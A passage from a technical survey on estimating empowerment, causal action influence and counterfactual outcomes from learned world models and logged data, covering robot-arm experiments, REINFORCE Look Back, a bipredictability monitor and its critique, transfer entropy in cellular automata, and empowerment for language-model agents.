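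*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates the influence of skills from a fixed dataset. It uses temporal-difference learning, which updates the prediction for one step from the prediction for the next and can therefore combine parts of different runs. Most of the methods it compares against measure only the information in the actions the original agent took, so their estimates depend on how that agent behaved. Researchers have also begun to estimate empowerment for language-model agents.

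The linear methods remain an alternative for systems with smooth dynamics. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that standard controllers use one distribution of actions to measure empowerment and a different one to act, and proposes a single distribution for both. For images and other high-dimensional observations, skill learning has largely replaced the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues. But most newer methods still rely on a learned lower bound, and nobody can directly measure how far it falls below the true empowerment.

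## Experiments that use learned world models for the missing trials

A variational bound measures how well a network can guess the action from its outcome. We can also train a network to predict the outcome from the state and the action, and then run the missing trials on that network. But most of these trials involve actions the agent didn't take in the given state, and the network learned only from actions the agent did take.

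### Causal action influence

A robot arm can move a block only when it is close enough to touch it, and early in training it seldom is. In 2021, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned model to find the moments when it is. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the action and the next state of one chosen object, given the current state, for an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. They estimate it in five steps:

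1. Train a network on the agent's ordinary experience to predict the object's next state from the current state and the action. Each prediction is a bell curve with a mean and a variance.
2. Take the state of interest and draw $K$ random actions.
3. Predict the object's next state for each of them.
4. Average the $K$ predictions. This mixture describes what would happen if the agent acted at random.
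5. Measure the KL divergence of each prediction from the mixture, and average the results.

As a formula, the estimate for object $j$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat C_j(s)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(s'_j\mid s,a_i)\,\Big\|\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(s'_j\mid s,a_k)\Big).$$

Suppose we draw four actions for an arm next to a block. Three leave the block where it is and one pushes it clearly away, so the mixture puts three quarters of its weight on "stays" and one quarter on "moves". The divergence is $\log_2(1/0.75)=0.415$ bits for each of the three and $\log_2(1/0.25)=2$ bits for the push, for an average of 0.81 bits. If the arm is across the table, all four predictions are the same and the average divergence is zero.

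This is the first iteration of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with predicted probabilities in place of known ones. Seitzer and colleagues stop there instead of searching for the best distribution of actions, so their measure, if computed exactly, is a lower bound on one-step empowerment. At the sticky door, it would be 0.311 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.322 bits. Jung and colleagues' agent has 99 actions that lead to one result and one action that leads to another, so the measure would be 0.08 bits instead of 1. A sample of 64 random actions would miss the unusual one 53 per cent of the time, and the estimate would then be zero.

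Sampling actions uniformly is still enough to decide whether the agent has any influence. If the outcome depends on the action under some distribution, at least two actions have different outcomes, so the dependence will appear under every distribution that includes all the actions. The result applies to the state rather than to a particular action, so an arm that pulls away from a block still has influence over it, because reaching out would have moved the block.

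With $K=64$, evaluating one state requires 64 network predictions and 4,096 comparisons between pairs of them. For the pendulum, Jung and colleagues' sampling method required 3.1 million density values per state, although it covered three actions instead of one. Seitzer and colleagues reduce computation by assuming normal distributions, so they can approximate each divergence with a formula. Training the network takes longer than using it. A full run on the simulated arm took roughly eight hours on three processor cores with the influence model and four hours without it.

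### How well it detects influence

Seitzer and colleagues tested detection in two simulations. In one, the agent slides along a line and has to knock an object into a target zone. In the other, a robot arm picks up a block. They compared causal action influence with three other scores: how uncertain the object's next position is, the attention weight a transformer network assigns to the action when it predicts the object, and whether the simulator registers contact.

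For each task, the table gives AUC and average precision. AUC is the chance that a random state with influence scores higher than a random state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is the share of flagged states that have influence, averaged over a range of thresholds.

| Score | Sliding: AUC | Sliding: precision | Arm: AUC | Arm: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
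| Uncertainty of next position | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Attention to the action | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Contact | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Contact does worse because it misses states where the arm could have touched the block but didn't. Uncertainty is high whenever the object's motion is hard to predict, whatever the reason.

The labels for the arm were approximate. Seitzer and colleagues labelled a state as having influence if the block lay within the distance the arm could cover in one step. When the gripper hovered near the block without touching it, the measure sometimes stayed close to zero even though the state was labelled as having influence. Detection was also harder in data from an arm that moved at random, where only 3.3 per cent of the states had influence.

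With its measured influence over the block as the only reward, the arm learned to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When this reward was added to the task's own, the arm reached a 60 per cent success rate four times as fast. Seitzer and colleagues also used the five-step calculation to choose exploratory actions, picking the action whose predicted outcome differs most from the mixture. This roughly halved the experience the arm needed.

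The largest single gain came from replaying past episodes in which the arm had more influence. Learning was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as with a standard method that replays the most surprising experiences. The speedup held even when a rotating table also moved the block, so the network had to separate the arm's effect from the table's. With all three changes, the arm succeeded 95 per cent of the time after 3,000 episodes.

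These uses require only that states with influence score higher than states without it, so they are weak evidence that the number of bits is right. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that somebody has already divided it into objects.

### Influence between agents

Two years earlier, Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used nearly the same calculation in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure influence between agents. At each step, an agent considers the other actions it could have taken, and a model predicts how each would have changed another agent's choice. The first agent's influence is how far the other agent's action probabilities, given the action actually taken, diverge from their average over all the alternatives, measured by KL divergence.

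Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for this influence. In two games where groups do better by cooperating, agents with the extra reward earned more in total. In one version, each agent learned to predict the others by watching them, so it didn't need access to their policies.

The influence reward averages over alternative actions weighted by the agent's own policy, whereas causal action influence weights them uniformly. An agent that always does the same thing therefore gets no influence reward, even if other agents would react strongly to a change in its behavior.

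### Two models that agree on every action

Empowerment and causal action influence depend only on the distribution of outcomes for each action. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that a learned world model can get these distributions from ordinary experience if there are no hidden common causes and coverage is full, the same conditions that applied to logs.

Answering a question about one past event requires more than these distributions. For example, if a robot pushed a block off a table, working out whether a gentler push would have kept it there requires holding the friction and chance disturbances as they were during the original push.

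Yang and colleagues show the gap with two tiny models. Let $U$ be a disturbance drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and let the agent have two actions.

| | Outcome of action 1 | Outcome of action 2 | Effect of switching from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $U$ | $U$ | $0$ |
| Model B | $U$ | $-U$ | $-2U$ |

The bell curve is symmetric, so $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution. Both models therefore make the same predictions for each action, and no number of trials with freshly drawn disturbances can distinguish them. But if the agent took action 1 and the outcome was 1.5, action 2 would have given 1.5 in model A and −1.5 in model B.

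If higher outcomes are better, switching never does harm in model A but makes half of all cases worse in model B. Yang and colleagues stress that the separate predictions therefore do not determine the probability of harm. Empowerment and causal action influence are zero in both models, because the action never changes the distribution of outcomes.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this problem is general. A generative world model turns a random number and an action into an outcome. To work out what would have happened if a past action had been different, we could look for the random number that produces the observed outcome, then feed it back in with the new action.

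However, we can relabel the random numbers separately for each action. For action 2, for instance, the model could use $-u$ wherever it used $u$. If the relabeling doesn't change the distribution of the random numbers, it doesn't change the distribution of outcomes for any action either. The model then fits the data exactly as well as before but pairs each outcome of action 1 with a different outcome of action 2, so training on ordinary experience can't favor one pairing over another.

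A larger network or unlimited logged data doesn't help. Even if we know the outcome distribution of every action exactly, any method for answering such questions has a worst-case error above zero. This error can be zero only in a deterministic world, because it has no random numbers to relabel. Statisticians have long known that experiments don't determine how one person's outcomes under two treatments are related. The paper cites this work, and its theorem extends the result to generative models that fit the data perfectly.

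### Reusing the observed surprise

Getting an answer therefore takes an assumption about how the disturbance acts. *Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simple correction for systems in which the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the average outcome that an ordinary world model predicts, the estimate for another action $a'$ is

$$\hat s'(a')=s'+\mu(s,a')-\mu(s,a).$$

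We start from the outcome that occurred and add the model's predicted difference between the action not taken and the action taken. Suppose a boat heads north and the model predicts it will travel 10 meters, but an unseen current carries it 3 meters west. If the boat had headed east instead, the model alone would predict a position 10 meters east of the start. Our method keeps the 3 meters of westward drift and predicts 7 meters east, which is right if the current is the same everywhere.

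If the average predictions are exact, the correction's expected squared error equals the variance, across disturbances, of the effect of switching actions. This error is zero if the disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the agent does. The paper proves that no other rule is exact in every such additive world.

The correction is also exact in model A. In model B it predicts $U$ when the true value is $-U$, so its expected squared error is four times as large as the error from ignoring the observed outcome and predicting the average.

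The effects of real forces rarely add exactly. If the current varies from place to place, the boat's heading affects which current it meets, but only after the boat has had time to move. For smooth motion, the paper proves that the squared error, as a fraction of the variance that the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the time between action and outcome, so halving that time cuts the fraction to about a quarter. In the worst case, no method that uses only ordinary experience and one observed outcome can improve on this rate.

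A worn motor violates the assumption because it delivers only a fraction of each command. Suppose that fraction averages 75 per cent but was 50 per cent in the event we observed. For a command of 4, the model predicted 3 and the outcome was 2, a shortfall of 1.

| Other command | True outcome | World model alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| −4 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The correction improves the answer for the stronger command but makes it worse for the reversed one. Collisions are another exception, since a slightly different push may miss the block.

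The paper tested this prediction by gradually changing the disturbance from a constant offset to a worn motor. The table gives the correction's squared error divided by the squared error of the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome. The correction helps only when this ratio is below 1.

| Disturbance | Theory | Simulated hand | Simulated ball-in-cup toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
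| Worn motor only | 2 | 2.01 | 1.97 |

The main experiments predicted physical quantities, such as joint angles, from camera images of simulated systems. In four of them, ordinary world models explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. The correction raised this to between 86 and 96 per cent without retraining the models. For an underwater vehicle, the figure reached 90 to 94 per cent, but this required sixteen times as much ordinary data.

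In another test, the task was to find, after a failed attempt, an action that would have reached the goal in that same event. The corrected models found one in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 14 to 23 per cent for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome. The difference shows how much information one outcome carries about its disturbance. It doesn't show that the corrected models are better at choosing an action in advance, when there is no outcome to use.

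Control engineers have long corrected for disturbances by reusing observed errors. The new results show when this correction also works for learned models that use images, and how large the error is when it fails.

### Look Back: comparing actions under the same luck

Some uses of counterfactuals don't require the right pairing. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to train a policy, and shows that a wrong pairing makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it.

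Their starting point is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it was followed by a high total reward, called the return. Part of any return is luck, so most versions subtract a baseline. One version, RLOO, runs $m$ trials from the same state and compares each return with the average of the others:

$$\text{weight}_j=G_j-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\ell\neq j}G_\ell.$$

Each weight multiplies the gradient that would make the actions in trial $j$ more likely. In RLOO, every trial has its own chance events. REINFORCE Look Back (RLB) uses the same formula, but only one trial actually happens. The other $m-1$ are counterfactual versions of it, with new actions and the same chance events.

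Suppose a better action adds 1 point to the return, while luck changes the return with a standard deviation of 10 points. If luck is independent across trials, we need about 800 pairs of trials to measure the difference between two actions with a standard error of 0.5. If both trials in a pair have the same luck and it affects them equally, one pair is enough. More generally, according to Yang and colleagues, when two actions' returns have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ under shared luck, sharing luck multiplies the number of trials needed by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.95 reduces it to one twentieth.

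Kim and colleagues prove that RLB is unbiased under these conditions:

- The chance events are independent of each other and of the agent's own random choices, and their distribution doesn't depend on the policy.
- The counterfactual outcomes are exact.
- The agent draws its actions afresh in every counterfactual trial.

"Exact" here means exact for some model that gives the right outcome distribution for every action. If either model A or model B is true, both qualify. Each counterfactual trial then has the right distribution on its own, and the baseline doesn't depend on which action we compare it with.

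The choice of pairing still affects the noise. If $U$ has a variance of 1 and each action gets one trial, the difference between the two outcomes has a variance of 0 under model A and 4 under model B. Independent trials would give 2, so a bad pairing can be noisier than no pairing. Kim and colleagues guarantee less noise than RLOO if luck that affects all actions equally is large compared with luck that affects them differently. For groups of four trials, the guarantee requires the standard deviation of the shared luck to be at least 3.8 times that of the other kind.

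### Results with learned counterfactuals

Kim and colleagues argue that a counterfactual model can be easier to learn than an ordinary world model. An ordinary model has to learn how often each chance event occurs, while a counterfactual model can take the event from the record and predict only what the action would change. They prove such an advantage for environments where the randomness is complicated and the effects of actions are simple.

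The proof assumes that the counterfactual model learns from pairs of outcomes with the same chance events. Those trials are missing from a log, but two of the three experiments used such pairs.

In one experiment, an agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should pick the same number, but random noise shifts its choice before the reward is calculated. REINFORCE and RLOO got much worse as the noise increased. RLB learned faster and more steadily. It performed best when it used a learned counterfactual model, which replaced three of every four real interactions.

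In the other experiment, many such agents shared a reward, so each agent's luck included the other agents' choices. With true counterfactuals and ten agents, one update would take 31 interactions: one real trial, plus three alternatives for each agent. Given the same number of interactions, a competing method that learns its baseline in hindsight beat this version of RLB. With learned counterfactual models, RLB needed only one real interaction per update and beat the competing method.

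The third experiment had no paired data. In the Chrome dinosaur game, the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds that appear at random. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next image of the game. They ran it backwards to find the noise that would produce an observed image, then ran it forwards from that noise with a different action.

By the relabeling argument, this noise need not represent the same event under both actions. In practice, the model mostly kept the obstacles in place, with an average obstacle pixel error of 2.34, compared with 9.57 when it generated the next image from scratch.

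The table compares the resulting policies over fifteen training runs, with the spread across runs after the ± sign.

| Source of the extra trials | Chance events | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | New (RLOO) | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Real game | Shared (RLB) | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Learned model | New (RLOO) | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
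| Learned model | Shared (RLB) | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

RLB with the learned model did better on average than RLOO with the real game. RLOO's collision rate has a spread nearly twice its average. Since the rate can't be negative, a few very bad runs probably explain much of the gap between the two methods. Shared chance events may help here mainly by making training fail less often.

### Errors for actions the agent rarely tried

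A learned model is least reliable for the actions we most want to know about, because it has few examples of them. If an agent chooses between two actions and takes one 99 per cent of the time, the random error in the predicted average outcome is about ten times as large for the other action, assuming both have equally noisy outcomes. For an action the agent never took, the prediction is a guess, so Seitzer and colleagues require the training data to include the kinds of actions they later sample.

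The correction for disturbances removes some of this error. If a model places the boat 2 meters too far north whatever its heading, the error cancels when we subtract one prediction from the other. But if the model is right for the usual heading and 2 meters off for the rare one, the answer is off by the full 2 meters. Errors are therefore less likely to cancel when we compare a common action with a rare one, and most of the comparisons we can make from a well-trained agent's log are of this kind.

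For measures of influence, model errors can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose 100 actions all have the same effect, but the model wrongly predicts a different outcome for one that the agent has never tried. Causal action influence would be 0.08 bits instead of zero. Empowerment would be a full bit, because maximizing over action distributions would give that one action half of the probability, just as it would if the different outcome were real.

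The opposite error is to miss an effect. Seitzer and colleagues found that it is sometimes difficult to train networks to predict how actions affect objects. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a related failure in which a model predicts plausible images but gives nearly the same internal state to actions with different consequences. For example, if a push moves an object hidden behind a screen, the camera image stays the same, so training a model to predict images does little to make it represent the movement.

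Zhou and Zhang trained their model to separate such futures. Success at pushing hidden objects rose from 65.1 per cent for the best alternative to 74.6 per cent, and success in a maze of similar-looking corridors rose from 67.3 to 78.9 per cent. In a kitchen task, the share of planning failures in which the planner chose a plan with a high predicted but low real value fell from 18.4 to 9.7 per cent. To learn which futures to separate, the model needed labels for the true outcome of each action, taken from the simulator's hidden state.

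An agent that explores by choosing actions with large predicted effects will try the actions whose effects it overestimates, and so collect data that it can use to correct those estimates. It may never try actions whose effects it underestimates, so those errors can persist, as they can with learned bounds on empowerment. If the agent has only a fixed log of past trials, it can't collect new data to correct either kind of error.

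### Errors over many steps

Each prediction in a long rollout starts from the previous one, so errors build up. If a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of making a serious mistake at each step, only about 36 per cent of its 50-step rollouts will be free of serious mistakes.

Kim and colleagues derive a bound on the bias that model error causes in RLB. With other quantities fixed, the bound is proportional to

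$$n(n+1)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{N}},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of paired training examples, and $\kappa$ measures how much more often the counterfactual trials visit some situation than the training data do. Doubling the number of steps takes about 16 times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. If the trials include an action that never occurs in the training data, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee at all.

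Most of the evidence doesn't depend on long rollouts. Causal action influence is measured one step ahead, and the experiments in *Counterfactual World Models* apply the correction to one transition at a time. The dinosaur game covers longer stretches, but its counterfactual trials take the chance events at every step from the recorded images, so the model doesn't have to generate the obstacles itself. None of these results shows that a learned model could supply the trials for five-step or ten-step empowerment.

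### Where the true answers come from

We can check a prediction about an action's effects without a simulator by letting a robot choose at random among the actions in question and comparing the outcomes with the predicted distributions. This would work for causal action influence on a real arm, but it would take many trials in similar states.

We can't check a counterfactual prediction this way, because each event has only one outcome. We have accuracy figures for the correction, and ratios that show when it helps, because a simulator could rerun the same event with another action. Yang and colleagues plan to test their model by copying a simulator's state and running different actions with the same random seed, but they report no results yet.

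A simulator can also supply the correct counterfactual outcomes for training. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, simulated two colliding discs and asked what would have happened if one of them had moved at a different velocity. They trained a network on simulated trajectories with and without such changes. A single small edit to the network's internal state was enough to start the intended alternative, which the network then continued for 12 steps. Edits meant to change position failed their control tests. Even in a simple world with known rules, a method that works for one kind of change may not work for another.

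Outside a simulator, we can sometimes repeat a trial while the disturbance persists, for example when a current is steady or a motor stays worn. Otherwise, the best available check is to compare how much outcomes vary under each action. If they vary much more under one action than under another, the disturbance must affect the two actions differently, and the correction is suspect. Equal variation doesn't show that the correction is valid, because models A and B both have it.

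## How well measures taken from records stand in for causal ones

Outside a simulator, a record is often all we have. The operator of a delivery robot can't rewind it to an earlier moment, and making it try random actions on a busy street could be dangerous. A measure that needs only the record can run all day with little overhead, and for some purposes it may not need to be causal.

### Monitoring a robot from its record

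The monitor built by Hafez and colleagues computes a ratio that they call bipredictability:

$$P=\frac{MI(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

$S$ is the agent's observation, $A$ its action, $S'$ its next observation and $MI$ mutual information. $P$ can't exceed 0.5, because $MI$ is at most the smaller of $H(S')$ and $H(S)+H(A)$, and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum.

The monitor works as follows:

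1. Standardize every variable and sort its values into three bins of equal width.
2. Take a window of 300 steps and count how often each combination of bins occurs.
3. Use the counts to compute $P$, the forward uncertainty $H_f=H(S'\mid S,A)$, the backward uncertainty $H_b=H(S,A\mid S')$, and the asymmetry $\Delta H=H_f-H_b$.
4. Move the window forward by 50 steps and repeat.
5. Raise an alarm if any of the four quantities is more than three standard deviations from its average during normal operation.

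Hafez and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 sensor readings and six motors. They trained 21 agents and exposed each to eight disturbances, for 168 trials in total. The disturbances were mild: noise of 1 to 4 per cent in the motors or 1 to 3 per cent in the sensors, a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the body, or gravity 10 per cent stronger than normal. Each trial had 50 episodes, and the disturbance began in the fifteenth.

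| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four quantities | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ | 73.2% | 74 |
| $H_f$ | 70.8% | 69 |
| $H_b$ | 69.6% | 75 |
| $\Delta H$ | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A delay of 42 windows is 2,100 steps, or about two episodes, and a delay of 184 windows is about nine episodes. The two medians cover different sets of trials because reward-based detection missed more than half of the disturbances, and its median excludes them.

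Even on its own, $P$ detected far more disturbances than reward did. A small disturbance can change how a robot moves well before it affects the robot's speed. But the advantage depended on the algorithm used to train the agents. For agents trained with SAC, the disturbances shifted the information measures by about 0.93 to 1.02 standard deviations and reward by 0.60. For agents trained with PPO, they shifted all the signals by about 0.5.

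Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for false alarms on separate undisturbed runs, so we have to estimate how many to expect. Each trial continues for about 36,000 steps after the disturbance begins, enough for 120 non-overlapping windows. If a signal follows a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of its values fall more than three standard deviations from the average. The chance of at least one false alarm in 120 windows is then 28 per cent for one signal and 73 per cent for four independent ones. The monitor's four quantities are closely related, so its true figure is probably between these two. Some of the 89.3 per cent may therefore be alarms that would have gone off without the disturbance.

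Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, tested a similar monitor on conversations between a small language model and three larger ones. They computed $P$ from how often each token occurred over 85 to 200 turns. The measures detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark they inserted. $P$ was significantly correlated with a standard measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's judgment of quality in only 15. $P$ seems to reflect the form of a conversation more than the quality of the answers.

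### High scores without any influence

Hafez and colleagues found that $P$ was about 0.33 for undisturbed HalfCheetah agents. They attribute the shortfall from the limit of 0.5 to an "informational cost of agency". In their account, an agent that responds to its observations uses part of the total uncertainty on the link between observation and action, which leaves less for predicting the outcome.

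A few simple cases show that $P$ doesn't track influence. Suppose the world has four states and cycles through them in a fixed order whatever the agent does. If the agent always takes the same action, $H(A)$ is zero. The observation and the next observation each have 2 bits of entropy, and each determines the other, so $P=2/(2+0+2)=0.5$, which is the highest possible score even though the agent has no influence.

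The table adds three variations in which the agent has four actions.

| World and agent | $P$ | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| World cycles, agent repeats one action | 0.50 | 0 |
| World cycles, agent acts at random | 0.33 | 0 |
| World cycles, agent's action matches the current state | 0.33 | 0 |
| Agent's action determines the next state, agent acts at random | 0.33 | 2 |

An agent with no control can have the same score $P$ as one with complete control. The score also drops to 0.33 for agents that act at random, so the drop doesn't require actions that respond to observations. The drop comes from the denominator of $P$. When an agent runs for a long time, $S$ and $S'$ are nearly the same list of readings, shifted by one step, so they have almost the same entropy $h$. The numerator is at most $h$, so $P$ can't exceed $h/(2h+H(A))$. Any variety in the actions lowers this limit, whether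 or not the actions have any effect.

This also affects the main comparison Hafez and colleagues use to support their account. A simulated double pendulum, which has no actions, scored about 0.48, and they attribute the difference between 0.48 and 0.33 to agency. But if we add a column of random numbers to the pendulum's record and call them actions, and they have as much entropy as the pendulum's state, $P$ drops from 0.48 to 0.32, although the pendulum moves exactly as before.

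The numerator does contain a part that concerns the agent's actions:

$$MI(S,A;S')=MI(S;S')+MI(A;S'\mid S).$$

Hafez and colleagues call the last term the agent's "active causal contribution". But it is the same conditional mutual information that was zero for the drone whose thrusters cancelled every gust, even though the thrusters had 1 bit of influence.

### What the bins can produce on their own

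The baseline of 0.33 has another possible explanation. Suppose no two observations in a 300-step window fall into the same combination of bins, and the same is true of the actions and next observations. Each of the three entropies is then $\log_2 300=8.23$ bits. The mutual information is also 8.23 bits, because each observation-action pair occurs with only one next observation. So $P$ is exactly 1/3, even if the numbers are random and unrelated. For a system without actions, the same calculation gives 1/2.

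HalfCheetah's readings can easily be this sparse. If each variable is divided into three bins, the 17 readings have about 129 million possible combinations and the six motors have 729, while a window has only 300 steps. Hafez and colleagues group the variables by body part, which reduces the number of combinations if they also compute the entropies separately for each part. A leg has three joints, each with an angle and a speed, so its readings have 729 combinations and its three motors have 27.

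We can calculate what to expect from independent random numbers that fill each bin equally often, for which the true value of $P$ is zero.

| Data in a 300-step window | $P$ | $\Delta H$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, whole body | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Random numbers, one leg | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| Trained agents | 0.33 | −0.56 |

The trained agents' $P$ is close to what noise would produce, so it isn't good evidence of a cost of agency. But their windows can't consist entirely of unique combinations, because $\Delta H$ would then be zero. Some observations must therefore recur with different actions. How often they recur depends on how the robot moves, which may be why the monitor works even if its estimate of $P$ is badly biased.

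Two of Hafez and colleagues' trials with other bins also fit this explanation. Four bins made the entropy estimates unreliable, and bins that each held the same share of the readings made the measures "flat" and "uninformative". Both changes spread the data over more combinations, and once nearly every combination occurs only once, $P$ stays near 1/3 whatever the robot does. A simple check would be to shuffle the next observations within each window and compute $P$ again. If $P$ stays at about 0.33, the baseline comes from the bins.

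More data would reduce this error, but the estimate would still depend on the choice of bins. Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, point out that predictive information in a continuous system depends on how finely we measure the states. In a deterministic system, it grows without limit as the resolution increases. They therefore divide a related measure, the information that a sequence's whole past gives about its future, into parts that depend on the resolution and parts that don't.

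Hafez and colleagues also misread the sign of the asymmetry. $\Delta H$ is forward minus backward uncertainty, so a value of −0.56 means that the backward uncertainty is larger. *The Informational Cost of Agency* interprets it as showing that the forward uncertainty is larger, while the companion paper interprets the same number correctly. Writing out the definition gives a simpler meaning:

$$\Delta H=H(S')-H(S,A)\approx-H(A\mid S).$$

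The approximation holds because $S$ and $S'$ have almost the same entropy, so the asymmetry mostly measures how hard it is to predict the agent's action from its observation. The asymmetry would be the same if the actions had no effect.

### Transfer entropy against information flow

We can test how closely a measure from the record matches a causal one in a system where we can compute both. Lizier and Prokopenko used an elementary cellular automaton, rule 54, in which a cell flips if at least one of its two neighbors is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The left neighbor therefore matters only when the right neighbor is 0. If cells were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the left neighbor would have 1 bit of influence half the time, or 0.5 bits on average.

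Lizier and Prokopenko computed the information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbor and compared it with several versions of transfer entropy. The "complete" version accounts for the receiving cell's past and its other neighbor.

| Measure | Steps of the receiving cell's past | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 |
| Complete transfer entropy | 16 | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy | 1 | 0.521 |
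| Information flow | Not applicable | 0.523 |

The versions with a long history give much lower values because most of the automaton is a regular background in which each cell repeats a cycle of up to four steps. We can predict a cell's next value from its own last 16 steps, so its neighbor adds almost no information. But the cycle exists only because the cells keep affecting each other, and changing one would change its neighbor.

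The two kinds of measure also highlight different parts of the automaton. Transfer entropy is high along the paths of gliders, which are patterns that travel across the background, because a glider's arrival is hard to predict from a cell's own past. Information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders, since every cell follows the same rule. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct. They recommend information flow for finding which cells affect each other, and transfer entropy for studying how the automaton processes information.

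With a single step of history, complete transfer entropy comes within 0.002 bits of information flow. It is then the conditional mutual information between the left neighbor and the cell's next value, given the current values of the cell and its right neighbor. The two measures nearly agree because those three cells are the only causes of the next value, all three were in the record, and every combination of their values occurred. The measures differ only in how much weight they give each combination.

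If we leave out a relevant cell, the result can be seriously wrong. A cell can't affect another cell two places away in a single step, but the map of ordinary transfer entropy between such cells looked much like the map for direct neighbors, because the source cell's value is correlated with that of the cell in between. Complete transfer entropy and information flow were both correctly zero. But Lizier and Prokopenko could compute the information flow here only by using the automaton's rule, because some combinations of the five cells involved never occurred.

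Complete transfer entropy can also give misleading results when some combinations are missing from the record. In an example from Lizier and Prokopenko, a short circuit near flammable material can start a fire, and so can an overturned oil stove. If every short circuit near flammable material coincides with an overturned stove, the record gives no reason to attribute the fire to the short circuit.

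A deterministic policy also leaves combinations of states and actions out of the record, so complete transfer entropy from the agent's actions is zero, however much control the agent has. Rule 54 is therefore an unusually easy case, and we can't infer from the close match there what to expect from a well-trained robot's log.

### Observed and causal autonomy in evolved agents

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared observational and causal measures across a population of agents. The comparison concerned how far an agent determines its own next internal state, rather than its effect on the world.

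The agents were tiny networks of binary units, with at most five sensors, four hidden units and three motors. They evolved to follow a winding path where symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest version of the task, the symbols always had the same meaning. In the other two, the meaning changed from trial to trial, so an agent did best if it worked out the meaning and remembered it. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and studied the 97 agents that could complete every path.

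One measure of autonomy is the uncertainty about an agent's internal state and motors that remains given its last four sensor readings. These agents are deterministic, so the remaining uncertainty must come from their earlier internal states. The observational version uses the states that occurred during the task. For the causal version, we set the agent to every possible state equally often and measure what it does next.

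The two versions correlated at 0.70 across the 97 agents. Albantakis also compared predictive information with its causal counterpart, effective information, and found a correlation of 0.78. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the causal measures that the observational ones account for, about 49 and 61 per cent.

Even this correlation overstates how well the observational measure distinguishes agents that do the same task. The observational measure was close to zero for nearly every agent in the easy task and about 1 bit for nearly every agent in the other two. That bit probably represents the remembered meaning of the symbols. The causal measure varied widely within each task, because evolution had produced many different networks that do the same job. Much of the correlation therefore probably reflects differences between the tasks.

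Recorded activity and activity produced by intervention can give opposite rankings of complexity. Albantakis measured complexity by how hard a record of the agents' activity was to compress. In recordings made during the task, agents from one of the memory tasks had the least complex activity. When Albantakis instead set the agents to every possible state and held their sensors constant, the same group had the most complex activity, because their networks were capable of behavior that the task did not require.

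These differences come from states that rarely or never occurred during the task. Hidden common causes don't explain them, since the record contained every unit in the network. Testing every state is easy in a network this small, because 12 binary units have only 4,096 possible states, but 40 units would have about a trillion. Albantakis notes that causal measures are harder to compute in practice because they require the full table of how the system moves from one state to the next.

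The observational measure may be the better choice for learning what a task demands of an agent, because it ignores differences between networks that don't affect how they behave on that task. But those differences matter for predicting how an agent would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

### Empowerment from the logs of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* applies the observational approach to agents that browse websites and use software tools. It proposes empowerment as a general measure of ability that doesn't require anyone to design tasks and score the results. The quantity it estimates is the "effective" kind, which depends on the agent's own policy:

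$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(s_*\mid s,a)}{p(s_*\mid s)}\right].$$

Here $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The value is high if knowing the agent's current action makes $s_*$ much easier to predict.

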